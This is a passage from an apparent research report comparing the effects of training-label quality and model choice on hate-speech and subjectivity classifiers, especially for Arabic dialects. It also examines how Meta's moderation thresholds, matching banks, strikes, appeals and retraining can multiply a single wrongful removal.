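The paper has better evidence that labelling criteria matter. Gröndahl and colleagues gave five of the trained models tweets that annotators had judged offensive but not hateful. Four classified most of them as hateful. The fifth appeared to do well only because over 40% of the words were missing from its vocabulary and it treated unknown words as a sign of harmless text. The researchers suspected that the models had learned to detect offensiveness because the labels mostly recorded that.

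The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The one pre-trained language model it tested scored 0.62 to 0.80 on the Twitter datasets, lower than the older methods. Gröndahl and colleagues called that result preliminary, and pre-trained models have since become the usual starting point.

Jaf and Barakat (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Public Hatespeech Datasets*, ran a similar test with a single BERT classifier and ten English datasets. The classifier's weighted F1, which gives larger classes more influence, ranged from 0.70 to 0.93 when it was trained and tested on the same dataset. When they trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other nine, the average fell to between 0.36 and 0.66. They conclude that the quality of a dataset's content matters more than its size.

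However, they did not change any labels, so their study has the same weakness. The dataset with the lowest scores contained images as well as text, but the classifier received only the text. Some posts may have been hateful because of their images.

A high score does not show that the labels are good. The 0.93 came from a version of the dataset in which Sap and colleagues had found that tweets in African American English were more likely to be labelled "offensive". Jaf and Barakat appear to have dropped the "offensive" tweets, leaving an easier choice between hateful and harmless ones. Gröndahl and colleagues had kept the offensive tweets, and their lowest within-dataset scores were on this dataset.

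### Changing the labels and the model

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a proper test. It collected about 40,000 judgements from 828 people in the United States on whether 6,822 English posts were toxic. Each post concerned one of eight groups, such as Muslims, women or Black people. Three members of that group and three outsiders judged each post. The two sides disagreed on 27.5% of posts, usually because the outsiders called a post toxic and the group members did not.

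The researchers trained three versions of LLaMA, an open language model from Meta, using the members' labels for one, the outsiders' labels for another and the majority label across both groups for the third. They also trained Gemma, a larger open model from Google, on the members' labels. They tested every version on 669 other posts and treated the members' labels as correct.

| Model | Training labels | Accuracy |
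|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (8 billion parameters) | None from this dataset | 64.3% |
| LLaMA | Outsiders | 72.3% |
| LLaMA | Majority of both | 74.9% |
| LLaMA | Group members | 75.2% |
| Gemma (12 billion parameters) | None from this dataset | 65.8% |
| Gemma | Group members | 74.7% |

Switching from outsiders' to members' labels raised LLaMA's accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while switching between LLaMA and Gemma changed it by only 0.5 points. This supports the claim that label quality matters more than the choice of model, but 2.9 points is about 19 posts, and chance could account for much of a gap that size. Members also supplied the test's correct answers, which is reasonable if they are the best judges of what harms them, but part of the advantage of training on their labels comes from that choice.

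The choice of model mattered more among systems without this training. Seven general-purpose models scored between 58.7% and 69.7%, a range of 11 points. Training on the outsiders' labels alone raised LLaMA's score by eight points, putting it above all seven. For this task, having some relevant labels mattered more than who supplied them.

Suvarna and colleagues did not train Gemma on the outsiders' labels, so we do not know whether those labels would have hurt its performance as much as they hurt LLaMA's. All their annotators were fluent in English, so the effect of replacing outsiders' labels could be larger in Arabic, where outsiders may also misread the posts.

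### Relabelling Arabic news sentences

The main Arabic evidence comes from CheckThat! 2025, a research competition in which one task was to classify sentences from news articles as subjective or objective. In preparation, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned smaller models and gave larger ones, including GPT-4, various instructions and examples. They report in *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025* that nothing they tried raised macro-F1 on the Arabic data above about 0.55.

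They suspected the labels. One sentence that urged other fronts to unite with the Palestinian people against "the enemy" was labeled "objective", although such politically charged language counted as subjective under the annotation guidelines. A plain announcement of a live broadcast of the 2022 World Cup opening was labeled "subjective".

Elbouanani and colleagues looked for other explanations. They translated the sentences into English, but the score stayed below 0.6, so the models' command of Arabic was probably not the main obstacle. A similar method scored 0.84 on Arabic data from the 2023 competition, which suggests that the task was manageable. When one of the researchers, a native Arabic speaker, relabelled some of the sentences, F1 rose to 0.65.

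That result is suggestive, but the paper does not report how many sentences the researcher relabelled, which model was used, or whether the sentences came from the training or test data. If they were test sentences, the score could have risen without any change in the model's answers. A single person's judgement is also a weak standard for a subjective task. News is normally written in Modern Standard Arabic, so the mistakes look like misapplied guidelines and are weak evidence about misread dialects.

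The competition's official results, however, suggest that the choice of model matters more. The teams' scores on the same Arabic test labels ranged from 0.43 to 0.69. That gap of 0.26 is more than twice the improvement from relabelling, although the two figures come from different test sets and the weakest entry may have been badly built.

Elbouanani and colleagues won with a score of 0.69, 0.10 ahead of the second team. Their entry combined several models and relied mainly on large ones given six labelled examples with their instructions. The team suggests that inconsistent labels did less damage to this system than to models trained on the whole dataset. If they are right, choosing a different kind of model can partly make up for bad training labels.

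### Relabelling hate speech data by machine

In *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the detection of implicit hate, which is expressed without open insults. They kept the same BERT model throughout and changed its training data, starting with four English datasets containing about 108,000 posts.

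Two experts and GPT-4o wrote 500 trusted examples, half of them harmful. The researchers trained BERT on one dataset and noted which trusted examples it got wrong. For each mistake, they found the 10 or 20 most similar training posts that had the same label as BERT's wrong answer. Those posts might have caused the mistake, so they tried removing them, having GPT-4o relabel them, or adding reworded versions. They repeated this up to 16 times. The process flagged 6% of the posts in one dataset and 49% in another.

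Relabelling had mixed results. The researchers tested the models on random samples of 1,000 posts from datasets the models had not been trained on. In 12 tests of general harmful speech, relabelling raised F1 in three and lowered it in nine, with an average change of −0.02. In 12 tests of implicit hate, it raised F1 in 11, with an average change of +0.04 across all 12. The 12.9-point improvement that Almohaimeed and colleagues highlight matches a test in which they removed the suspect posts. Relabelling the same posts gave an improvement of 9.2 points.

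Even these gains may be overstated, because the researchers picked the best version of each training set by hand after seeing the results.

In all 12 general tests, the models trained on relabelled data found a larger share of the harmful posts. F1 fell in most of these tests, so the models must also have flagged more posts labelled harmless. GPT-4o seems to have applied a broader standard of harm than the original annotators. Whether the new labels are better depends on whose standard is right, but a broader standard is worse for someone whose harmless post is removed.

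The researchers also had GPT-4o relabel the suspect posts in the test sets. Scores were higher in 11 of the 12 general tests than when it relabelled only the training posts. This is weak evidence that the labels had improved, since a model trained on GPT-4o's labels should score better when GPT-4o also supplies some of the test labels.

Relabelling test data by hand can also change scores considerably. *Digital Guardians* (2025) compared several systems on reader comments from German newspapers, before and after people revised the test labels. The best version of GPT-4o improved by 17% on the study's combined score, from about 0.71 to 0.83. GPT-4o versions scored highest on both sets of labels, so a developer choosing by that score would have picked the same model.

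*Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) corrected the label on each post using other posts by the same person. Three language models matched only 36–46% of the original hate speech labels, but matched more of the corrected ones. Such corrections allow a fairer evaluation of a model but don't change its decisions.

### What better models achieve with the same labels

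Researchers have tried several generations of models on the same Bangla dataset of about 15,000 social media comments, labelled positive, neutral or negative. Many of the comments include regional words. In 2021, the best method, which looked for short sequences of words and characters, had an F1 of 0.65. Elahi, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Noise Reduction Methods in Sentiment Analysis*, reached 0.75 with BanglaBERT, a language model pre-trained on Bangla. The data and labels were the same apart from the removal of some duplicates, so nearly all of this gain came from the model.

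A stronger model does not always help with the posts that matter most. *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026) tested six models on a dataset of mostly implicit hate. Accuracy rose from 65.5% for a method based on word frequencies to 75.7% for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. But macro-F1 stayed between 0.41 and 0.49 for all six, which suggests even the best model handled some classes badly.

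Part of a model's advantage comes from the text it was trained on before it saw any labels, and better labels cannot fully replace what it learned from that text. A model trained on a lot of Yemeni Arabic may learn from context that *zamel* can mean a kind of singing. A model trained on almost none would have to learn this from the labelled examples, and there may be only a few.

There is little direct evidence that label quality matters more than the choice of model. Elahi and colleagues found that seven pre-trained models scored between 0.68 and 0.75 on the same Bangla labels. In the preparatory tests for CheckThat! 2025, a model pre-trained on Arabic scored 0.55 and a multilingual pre-trained model scored 0.51. Neither comparison isolates the effect of dialect coverage, because the models also differed in other ways. General improvements in models may not improve results in every language.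 In the tests by Sabadin and colleagues, more capable systems still performed close to chance on Arabic.

Training methods can also limit the damage from wrong labels. According to Almohaimeed and colleagues, Liu and colleagues observed that models tend to learn from correctly labelled examples first and memorise the wrong labels later, and designed a method to discourage that memorising. Jinadu and Ding's method predicts each annotator's labels separately to find likely mistakes. It raised F1 by about ten points in tests that included a hate speech dataset.

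Neither method is likely to help with a false friend that every annotator misreads, because the wrong label does not stand out.

### A result that does not concern labels

In the Bangla study, Elahi and colleagues tried to remove noise from the comments, such as spelling mistakes, mixed languages and regional words. They did not change the sentiment labels, so the study is not evidence about label noise. *MultiSoc-4D* (Pramanik, Antu and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless cites it as a sign that current techniques for dealing with label noise may not work well, which would count against spending money on better labels if it were right.

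Elahi and colleagues cleaned the comments by translating them into English and back into Bangla with Google Translate. All seven models then did slightly worse, with BanglaBERT falling from 0.75 to 0.72. Native speakers had approved only 38% of the translations in a sample, and the researchers think changes in meaning explain the lower scores. The study gives a reason not to rewrite dialect in a more standard form before classifying it, but it doesn't show whether correcting labels helps.

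Pramanik and colleagues' own experiment provides more relevant evidence. They had four commercial language models label more than 58,000 Bangla comments, then trained over 40 other models on those labels. In a sample of 500 comments that human annotators also labelled, the four models missed about 80% of the hateful ones on average.

The choice of model noticeably affected scores only when the researchers tested the trained models on more machine-labelled comments. In that test, the best score for detecting hate was 0.77 for BanglaBERT, 0.74 for a model covering several Indian languages and 0.71 for a general-purpose chat model. Against the human labels, all three scored 0.48 or 0.49, about the same as a program that never flagged anything.

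The differences between models disappeared once people supplied the correct answers, but this may not be strong support for the claim, because the three models did just as badly against one commercial model's labels for the same 500 comments. The sample may have been unusually hard, or hateful comments may have been too rare for the models to learn from. The researchers also did not train any model on human labels, so they cannot say how much training on better labels would have helped.

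### When better labels matter more

Labels are likely to matter more than the model when annotators repeat the same mistake, every candidate model is trained on their labels, and the models are close in ability. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 10% of benign posts in one dialect, with 6 percentage points due to words that annotators misread in the training data and 4 due to the model's own mistakes. A new model that makes half as many mistakes of its own would still flag 8% of benign posts, while correcting the labels would reduce the figure to 4%.

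In a better-labelled dialect, misreadings might account for only 1 of the 10 points. The new model would then cut the rate to 5.5%, while correcting the labels would cut it only to 9%. The same company could therefore need better labels for one dialect and a better model for another.

An ordinary test could lead the company to the wrong choice if the test labels contain the same misreadings, because the 6% in the first dialect would count as correct detections. When the company bought the new model, the recorded false positive rate would fall from about 4% to about 2%. The problem would appear to have halved, although four-fifths of the wrongly flagged posts would remain.

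Label quality probably does not matter more than the choice of model when wrong labels are few and scattered, because they have little effect on a good model. The same is probably true when the current model has learned little of the dialect, or when a much stronger model becomes available. The models in *ModelCitizens* and CheckThat! 2025 date from 2025 or earlier, so changing the model may now help more than those experiments suggest.

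Training labels also matter less for a system that works mainly from a written policy and a handful of examples. It can still misread a dialect because of what it learned in pre-training, and the company will need correct test labels to detect this.

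## How moderation systems multiply a single error

One wrong moderation decision can affect far more than one post, because the platform may remove every copy of the post, penalise the account that shared it and use the decision to train its software. Most public evidence about these steps comes from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. This evidence shows how errors multiply, but it rarely shows that a misread dialect caused them.

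The table separates the documented links from those that remain inferences.

| Step | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Software scores posts, and Meta has at times lowered the score at which it acts | Misread training labels raise the scores of harmless posts in some dialects |
| Human review | Reviewers have upheld wrong flags | They did so because they misread the dialect |
| Copying | One wrong decision has removed many identical images | Misreadings of a dialect have spread this way |
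| Strikes | Wrongful removals have led to penalties on accounts | Speakers of badly labelled dialects receive more of them |
| Reduced visibility | Strikes can reduce an account's reach | Wrongful strikes explain the loss of reach that users reported |
| Appeal | Wrongful strikes stay in place if the user does not appeal | Appeals fail more often when reviewers do not know the dialect |
| Retraining | Reviewers' decisions train Meta's software | Their mistakes survive in later models and cause new removals |

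### Flags and human review

Meta's software can act on a post before anyone reads it. According to *How Meta prioritizes content for review* (2024), the software handles the easier cases and people review the harder ones, starting with posts that could do serious harm, are spreading quickly or probably break the rules. Human review catches some errors when the software has low confidence in its decision, but it does not help when the software makes a wrong decision with high confidence. This may happen with a false friend, a word whose meaning differs between dialects, if annotators usually misread it.

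Human reviewers can repeat an algorithm's error instead of correcting it. WIRED's *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close* (2021) describes a case from the Facebook Papers, internal documents disclosed by former product manager Frances Haugen. In 2020, Hosam El Sokkari, a former head of the BBC's Arabic service, found that he could not livestream on Facebook, which said that his 2017 post promoted terrorism. The post, in Egyptian Arabic, criticised a conservative Muslim cleric. Algorithms had flagged it and human reviewers had agreed. Facebook later locked his account over several other posts. An internal investigation found that staff who reviewed a set of his posts had wrongly acted against them 90% of the time. Facebook reinstated the posts after learning of the mistake.

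Such a high error rate on one person's posts suggests a shared cause, but WIRED's account does not establish that the reviewers misread Egyptian Arabic. They may have misapplied the rule on terrorism. A dialect problem is plausible because, according to one of the documents, locally recruited staff in Casablanca did most of Facebook's Arabic review, which made errors on content from outside North Africa "virtually guaranteed".

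The reviewers' tools could also lead them towards a wrong decision. Meta gives reviewers software that highlights slurs and the names of dangerous organisations, based on the region where the review takes place. If a list used in Morocco included *zamel*, the software would highlight the word in a Yemeni post about singing. The writer's region therefore matters as well as the reviewer's.

### The disputed 77% figure

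The most quoted statistic about Arabic in the Facebook Papers comes from an internal document of December 2020. WIRED reported that algorithms for detecting terrorist content in Arabic wrongly flagged posts 77% of the time. *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (Associated Press, 2021) gave the same percentage for human moderators. A Facebook spokesperson told WIRED that the figure was wrong and that the company had seen no evidence of such poor performance.

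Neither article explains what the 77% is a percentage of. It probably means that 77% of the flagged posts were harmless. It cannot plausibly be a false positive rate, because Facebook would then have flagged more than three-quarters of all harmless Arabic posts. If the software flagged 1,000 posts out of a million, and 770 of those flagged were harmless, most of its flags would be wrong, but the false positive rate would be below 0.1%. Even if the 77% is correct, it does not show how likely an Arabic speaker was to lose a harmless post.

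The Associated Press also found that Facebook had recorded errors in nearly half of the Arabic takedowns that users appealed. The error rate for all Arabic takedowns was probably lower, since people have more reason to appeal when they believe a takedown was wrong.

Facebook would have struggled to get better training data with the staff it had. The document on dialects called for workers who understood the full range of Arabic, both to find harmful content and to train algorithms for different dialects. It also said that a lead engineer thought such systems were impossible to build, and that the company barely had enough content to maintain its existing Arabic classifier.

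### Lower thresholds during a war

Even with the same classifier, a platform can make more errors if it lowers the score at which it acts. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, hateful comments surged on Instagram, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments in the Palestinian Territories* (2023). According to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* (2023), which summarises the Journal's report, Meta first lowered the threshold for offensive content in the region from 80% to 40%. When violating comments kept appearing from the Palestinian territories, it lowered the threshold there to 25%. A Meta spokesperson said that more Palestinian comments broke the rules, so the company needed a lower threshold to match its results elsewhere.

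If the scores were accurate probabilities, a comment that scored exactly 25% would be three times as likely to be harmless as to break the rules. Wrong training labels make a low threshold even riskier. The next table applies the earlier formula for label noise to a dialect in which annotators label 30% of benign posts hateful and 5% of hateful posts benign. These error rates are illustrative and do not come from Palestinian Arabic.

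| Threshold | With correct training labels, the system acts on posts whose true probability of being hateful is above | With the wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | It acts on every post |

At the lowest threshold, the system acts on every post because even a post that is certainly harmless scores 0.30. A high threshold had limited the damage from wrong labels, and lowering it removed that protection.

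The Journal reported that Meta's tools had performed poorly on Palestinian Arabic, which might also explain why hostile comments kept getting through. A classifier that performs poorly on a dialect may give middling scores to both hostile and harmless comments, so a lower threshold catches more of each. Meta's explanation, that more comments broke the rules, would also fit, and the published figures are not enough to distinguish between the two.

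Meta has confirmed the main change but not these exact percentages. It acknowledged in the BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories* (2024) that it had toughened its moderation of Palestinians' comments on Instagram, which it called a necessary response to a "spike in hateful content". An engineer had warned in internal messages that the change might introduce a new bias against Palestinian users. Meta said it had since reversed the policy changes it made at the start of the war, but did not say when.

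Meta also told the Oversight Board that it had lowered its thresholds for removing violent and graphic content, and for its hate speech, incitement and bullying classifiers. It said these changes applied to content from Israel and Gaza in all languages. According to the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* (2023), Meta had not restored the earlier thresholds for graphic content as of 11 December 2023. The Board accepted that a crisis can justify temporary restrictions, since a lower threshold also catches dangerous posts that would otherwise be missed.

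The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* (2023) gives an example of the comments Instagram suppressed during this period. Instagram moved such comments to the bottom of the list, where users had to click to see them. Meta said it hid the flag only in contexts that broke its rules, but The Intercept saw several hidden comments that mentioned no banned group. A low threshold could have caused these errors, although the article does not establish that it did.

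### Matching banks and block lists

Once Meta has judged an image or video, it can apply the same decision to every copy. It converts the file into a string of data called a hash and stores the hash in a Media Matching Service bank. When someone posts the same file, the system matches its hash to the stored one and can delete the post without a new review.

The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) shows how one reviewer's mistake can lead to a wrongful removal. In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon based on the crest of the national police, with three officers beating a person on the ground. Facebook removed it 16 months later because it matched an image that a human reviewer had mistakenly added to a bank of images related to criminal organisations. The user appealed, and Meta upheld the removal under a different rule. It later accepted that both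 decisions were wrong.

Meta had also removed the same cartoon from other people's posts. They appealed 215 of the removals and won 210 of those appeals. Each successful appeal corrected one post but left the image in the bank, where it could cause more removals. Meta did not allow the Board to publish the total number of removals, which was at least 215.

Two safeguards had failed. Meta says that two reviewers must agree before an image enters a bank under this policy, which guards against unrelated slips but not against a misreading that both reviewers share. The cartoon also triggered Meta's alert for images with many successful appeals, but nobody had removed it from the bank a month later, when the Board raised the case. Meta then restored the posts and reversed the penalties. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes testing a "hygiene sweep"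 that uses appeals to find such mistakes.

The ruling documents the copying mechanism, though it does not suggest that anyone misunderstood the cartoon's Spanish. A misreading of a meme's Arabic caption could spread through a bank in the same way, but it is uncertain how far. Meta takes part in a database of hashes that several companies share to detect terrorist content, but in its comment on the case, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2022) found it unclear whether Meta's own banks include those hashes.

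Banks can also spread a correction. In the Al-Shifa case, about a video from a Gaza hospital, Meta reversed a wrongful removal and added a separate copy of the video to a bank so that identical posts would stay up behind a warning screen.

Block lists work more crudely, by matching a word or hashtag. In May 2021, during protests and clashes around Jerusalem's Al-Aqsa Mosque, an employee in Meta's outsourced services added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags, which hid it from search results. According to BSR, the employee was working from an updated US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. People had been using the hashtag widely to refer to the mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites. QUT's *Social media platforms are complicit in censoring Palestinian voices* (2021) cites a BuzzFeed report that Instagram also removed posts with the hashtag in English or Arabic.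 Facebook said it had restricted the posts in error and later apologised.

One person's entry therefore affected everyone who used or searched for the hashtag. The mistake did not depend on a classifier error, so better training labels would not have prevented it, but someone who knew the region probably would have. Meta (2022), in its response to BSR, says that its internal experts must now approve keywords proposed by outside contractors.

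Some wrongful removals of political posts have no known connection to dialect. Combs (2026) reports in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* that the Oversight Board criticized Meta for removing posts about an American protest movement and a Brazilian election. Meta blamed technical glitches.

### Strikes and the odds of getting one

When Meta removes a post, it may also record a strike against the account. The penalties in Meta's *Restricting accounts* (2024) for most violations on Facebook are:

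| Strikes | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 1 | Warning |
| 2–6 | Temporary loss of some features, such as posting in groups |
| 7 | No posting or commenting for 1 day |
| 8 | No posting or commenting for 3 days |
| 9 | No posting or commenting for 7 days |
| 10 or more | No posting or commenting for 30 days |

Breaking the rules on dangerous organisations can bring extra restrictions from the first strike, including the loss of live video. However, Meta describes its penalties inconsistently, as the Oversight Board pointed out in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). According to Meta's *Disabling accounts* (2025), a user may receive 30-day restrictions, or lose the account, after five strikes. The Board also learned that Instagram does not suspend accounts temporarily. An Instagram user can lose access to live video and then, after further strikes, the whole account.

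Even a small error rate can make a wrongful strike likely for someone who posts often. Suppose the software checks $n$ harmless posts and wrongly flags each one with probability $f$. If every wrong flag leads to a strike and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful strike is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If errors are independent, a false positive rate of 1% gives a 63% chance that at least one of 100 posts is wrongly flagged, and a rate of 3% gives a 95% chance. If appeals reversed half of the errors at random, the chances that at least one error remains would fall to 39% and 78%.

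These rates are only illustrations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* states that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram. At 0.1%, the chance of losing at least one of 100 posts would be about 10%. According to figures quoted by Social Media Today, more than 90% of Meta's removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. These global averages could hide a much higher error rate in one dialect, and they can change quickly. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* mentions a temporary increase of more than 100% in the number of false positives.

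A single strike usually brings only a warning. If each post had a 3% chance of drawing a wrongful strike, and the errors were independent, a person would have about a 3% chance of collecting seven or more wrongful strikes from 100 posts, enough for a one-day block. At a 1% error rate, the chance would be less than one in 10,000. Long blocks caused by errors should therefore be rare if the errors are independent.

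### Why strikes cluster on people who post about a conflict

Someone who writes about the same conflict every day keeps using the same names, hashtags and phrases, so if the software misreads one of them, it will probably misread it again. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), in a longer version of the Associated Press story, reported that a "vast vocabulary of everyday words" had become off-limits to Arabic speakers on Facebook.

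Clustering changes who bears the errors even when the average rate stays the same. Suppose 1,000 people each write 100 harmless posts and the system wrongly flags 1% of them, or 1,000 posts. If the errors are independent, about 630 people receive at least one strike and almost nobody receives ten. Now suppose the same 1,000 errors all fall on 50 people who write about a war, at a rate of 20%. Those 50 people receive about 20 wrongful strikes each, and nearly all of them reach the level for a 30-day block.

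Posts about a conflict may also attract more checks. Syrian journalists and activists told the Associated Press that supporters of President Bashar Assad reported dissidents' posts in large numbers to have them removed. Each report gives the system another chance to make a mistake. Earlier errors can also count against the user, because Meta considers an account's strike history when someone reports the account.

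Meta's rules on dangerous organisations add to the problem because people writing about a war often have to name armed groups. The Oversight Board has described wrongful removals under this policy as "all too frequent". It recommended that Meta evaluate its automated enforcement of the policy, but Meta declined.

Several rules limit how quickly strikes accumulate. According to Meta's *Counting strikes* (2025), strikes expire after a year, and several posts removed at once may count as a single strike. Meta does not count posts more than 90 days old for most violations, or more than four years old for more severe ones. Users can also clear some first strikes with a short educational exercise, as Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* explains. During the war that began in 2023, Meta stopped issuing strikes for automatic removals based on matching banks,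 though it still removed the posts.

Before February 2023, Facebook had harsher rules that quickly led to month-long blocks, even for minor or accidental violations (Fortune, 2023).

### Israel and Palestine in May 2021

Those earlier rules were in force in May 2021, when protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem escalated into an 11-day war in Gaza. BSR's review of Meta's conduct drew on internal data, individual cases and interviews. It found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user.

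Meta's software also detected potentially violating Arabic posts at a much higher rate than Hebrew ones. BSR attributed this largely to Meta's policies, which reflected American law on terrorist organisations, and to the company having a hostile-speech classifier for Arabic but none for Hebrew. Abuse in Hebrew was therefore more likely to stay online, and the loss of Hebrew-speaking moderators in the preceding weeks made this worse. Meta also wrongly removed some Israelis' posts and failed to remove some Arabic incitement to violence against Israelis.

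BSR identified the accumulation of "false" strikes as a key problem. When Meta wrongly removed people's posts, the resulting strikes reduced the reach of their accounts. This did more harm to activists and journalists, who needed to reach others during the fighting. Palestinians were also at greater risk of the heaviest penalties because Hamas, which Meta bans as a dangerous organisation, governed Gaza. Meta's rules made no exception for praising Hamas's work in government.

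Human review was a weaker safeguard when cases surged. Markets staff at Meta told BSR that cases rose as much as tenfold on peak days, and the company did not have enough reviewers who spoke Arabic or Hebrew.

BSR listed two possible causes of the excess removals for Meta to investigate: Arabic classifiers may have made more errors on Palestinian Arabic, and Meta may not have sent posts to reviewers who understood the dialect. It did not establish that either caused the removals. Later in the review, BSR went further and called the classifiers "likely less accurate" for Palestinian Arabic, because the dialect is less common and the training data probably repeats the mistakes of reviewers who lack linguistic and cultural knowledge. The Intercept later quoted that judgement as something the review "found", but BSR published no error rates for any dialect.

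The comparison between Arabic and Hebrew is also limited because nobody knew how much content in each language broke the rules. If more Arabic than Hebrew posts discussed banned groups, reviewers of Arabic would have faced more difficult decisions and could have made more errors, even if they understood every word. BSR also considered Meta's internal data too unreliable to publish in detail, so outsiders cannot check the size of the difference.

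Meta said its 2022 response should not be taken as agreement with BSR's findings. It committed to carrying out ten of the 21 recommendations in full and four in part, and was still assessing whether it could send Arabic posts to reviewers by dialect. It also announced a Hebrew classifier, but in October 2023 the Journal reported that Meta had not been using its Hebrew hostile-speech classifier on Instagram comments because it had too little data for the classifier to work properly. Hebrew had fewer wrongful removals per user than Arabic in 2021, but still had weaker protection against abuse.

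### Hidden penalties and failed appeals

A user can challenge a penalty only after learning about it. At the time of BSR's review, Meta told people when it made their accounts harder to find in searches, but not when it placed their posts lower in other users' feeds. Many Palestinians reported losing reach in May 2021. False strikes are one possible explanation, but BSR identified others: Meta had deliberately reduced the visibility of all repeatedly reshared posts in the region, and two Instagram faults had affected stories worldwide.

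A successful appeal restores the post and removes the strike. But BSR found that false strikes stayed on the accounts of people who had not appealed, so the system depended on users to find its errors.

An appeal may also fail for the same reason as the original decision. In the Al-Shifa case, Meta's software removed an Instagram video that showed injured and apparently dead people, including children, outside a hospital in Gaza. The software then rejected the user's appeal because its classifiers indicated "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules. After the Oversight Board selected the case, Meta accepted that it should not have removed the video. The error concerned graphic images, but an automatic appeal could fail in the same way for a post containing a false friend, because the same classifier would probably repeat a mistake that a person who knew the dialect might catch.

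The Board received more than 750 public comments for its 2026 case on account bans. Many came from people who said they could not appeal or that no person seemed to have considered their appeal. These people had a reason to complain, so their comments cannot be used to estimate how often appeals fail. In March 2026, as it began giving AI systems more enforcement work, Meta said that people would still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

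### Do wrong decisions train the next model?

Meta documents the first part of a retraining loop in *How Meta prioritizes content for review*, which states that the company uses every reviewer's decision to train its technology. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022) calls this a "human-technology feedback loop" and explains that reviewers also record which policy a post violated.

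The claim that mistaken decisions lead to new wrongful removals is an inference. Nobody has published an experiment showing that retraining a classifier on Meta reviewers' misreadings of a dialect makes it wrongly remove more posts. BSR considered it likely that the classifiers reproduced reviewers' errors, but did not test this. The effect also depends heavily on whether Meta corrects the training label when a user wins an appeal, which the company does not explain in either of its two descriptions of the process.

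Retraining can make a labeling error more frequent. Suppose reviewers label 60% of harmless posts containing a certain false friend as hateful. A classifier trained on those labels might give each of these posts a score of 0.6. If it flagged everything above 0.5, it would flag all of them, and if the company used those flags as new training labels, the error rate in the labels for these posts would rise from 60% to 100%. If the classifier instead flagged only 60% of them, the error rate would stay the same.

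*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) studied this kind of process in image classification, visual role-labelling and language modelling. Retraining a model on its own outputs could make it more useful while amplifying its biases. The process was more stable when the outputs kept roughly the same proportions as the training data, as in the 60% example. Meta, however, describes training models on reviewers' decisions. This would limit the amplification if reviewers judged posts independently of the software. The amplification would be greater if they tended to accept the software's flags or if Meta also trained models on automatic removals.

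Feedback can reduce bias. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) simulated several kinds of loop in a system that recommends content. One eliminated an existing measurement bias, while another introduced a new one.

Whether the error rate falls depends largely on who supplies the new labels. In the false-friend example, suppose half the new labels come from a classifier that repeats the 60% error rate, and half from dialect speakers who label every post correctly. The error rate falls to 30% after one round and 15% after two. If the other half comes from reviewers who share the original misreading, the rate stays at 60% no matter how often the company retrains the model.

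## Who bears the errors, and how far labels are to blame

Women, LGBT people, journalists and people who document conflicts describe platforms removing their harmless posts, and many also describe abuse that platforms left online. These accounts are good evidence that errors affect at-risk users, but much weaker evidence about what causes the errors, because users cannot see how a platform reached a decision and several causes of wrongful removal have nothing to do with labels.

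### Users in the Maghreb

*Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024) is a study of content moderation in Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group. Elswah interviewed six content moderators, six current or former employees of large platforms and two digital rights advocates, held five focus groups with more than 25 internet users, and surveyed 111 people online.

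About 41% of survey respondents said a platform had removed or restricted something they posted. They most often blamed political reasons, and only seven people thought the platform did not understand their language. Most participants said they faced the heaviest restrictions during the war in Gaza. One Moroccan creator usually got 20,000 views on an Instagram story but barely 1,000 on stories that mentioned Palestine.

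That drop may not have been an error. A former Meta policy employee told Elswah that platforms can reduce the reach of whole topics or of accounts that often break their rules. Meta had recently announced that it would stop recommending political content on Instagram. Some followers may also have skipped the stories.

People changed how they posted to avoid losing posts. Some uploaded random material alongside a post they expected the platform to restrict. Others replaced letters with numbers, or left out the dots that distinguish many Arabic letters and added spaces, as in Elswah's example of the greeting "blessed Friday". Some used a watermelon emoji for the Palestinian flag, and others avoided certain words. These tricks can work until the platform retrains its software. They also make posts harder to read, so an annotator who already struggles with the dialect has to work out the spelling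 as well.

The interviews with moderators give more direct evidence about misunderstanding. Arabic-speaking moderators at TikTok and Meta said they reviewed posts from across the Arab world, whatever their own dialect. One said most mistakes happened because moderators did not understand the language. This is one person's impression, and the moderators were also short of time. One moderator at TikTok reviewed about 170 videos a day and had between 20 seconds and a minute to decide on each. With more time, a moderator might have asked a colleague about an unfamiliar word.

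Several researchers from the region told Elswah that annotators who did not speak Maghrebi dialects had labeled datasets inaccurately. Elswah concludes that these labels lead to unjustified removals, but the study did not examine any labels or test a classifier.

### Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua

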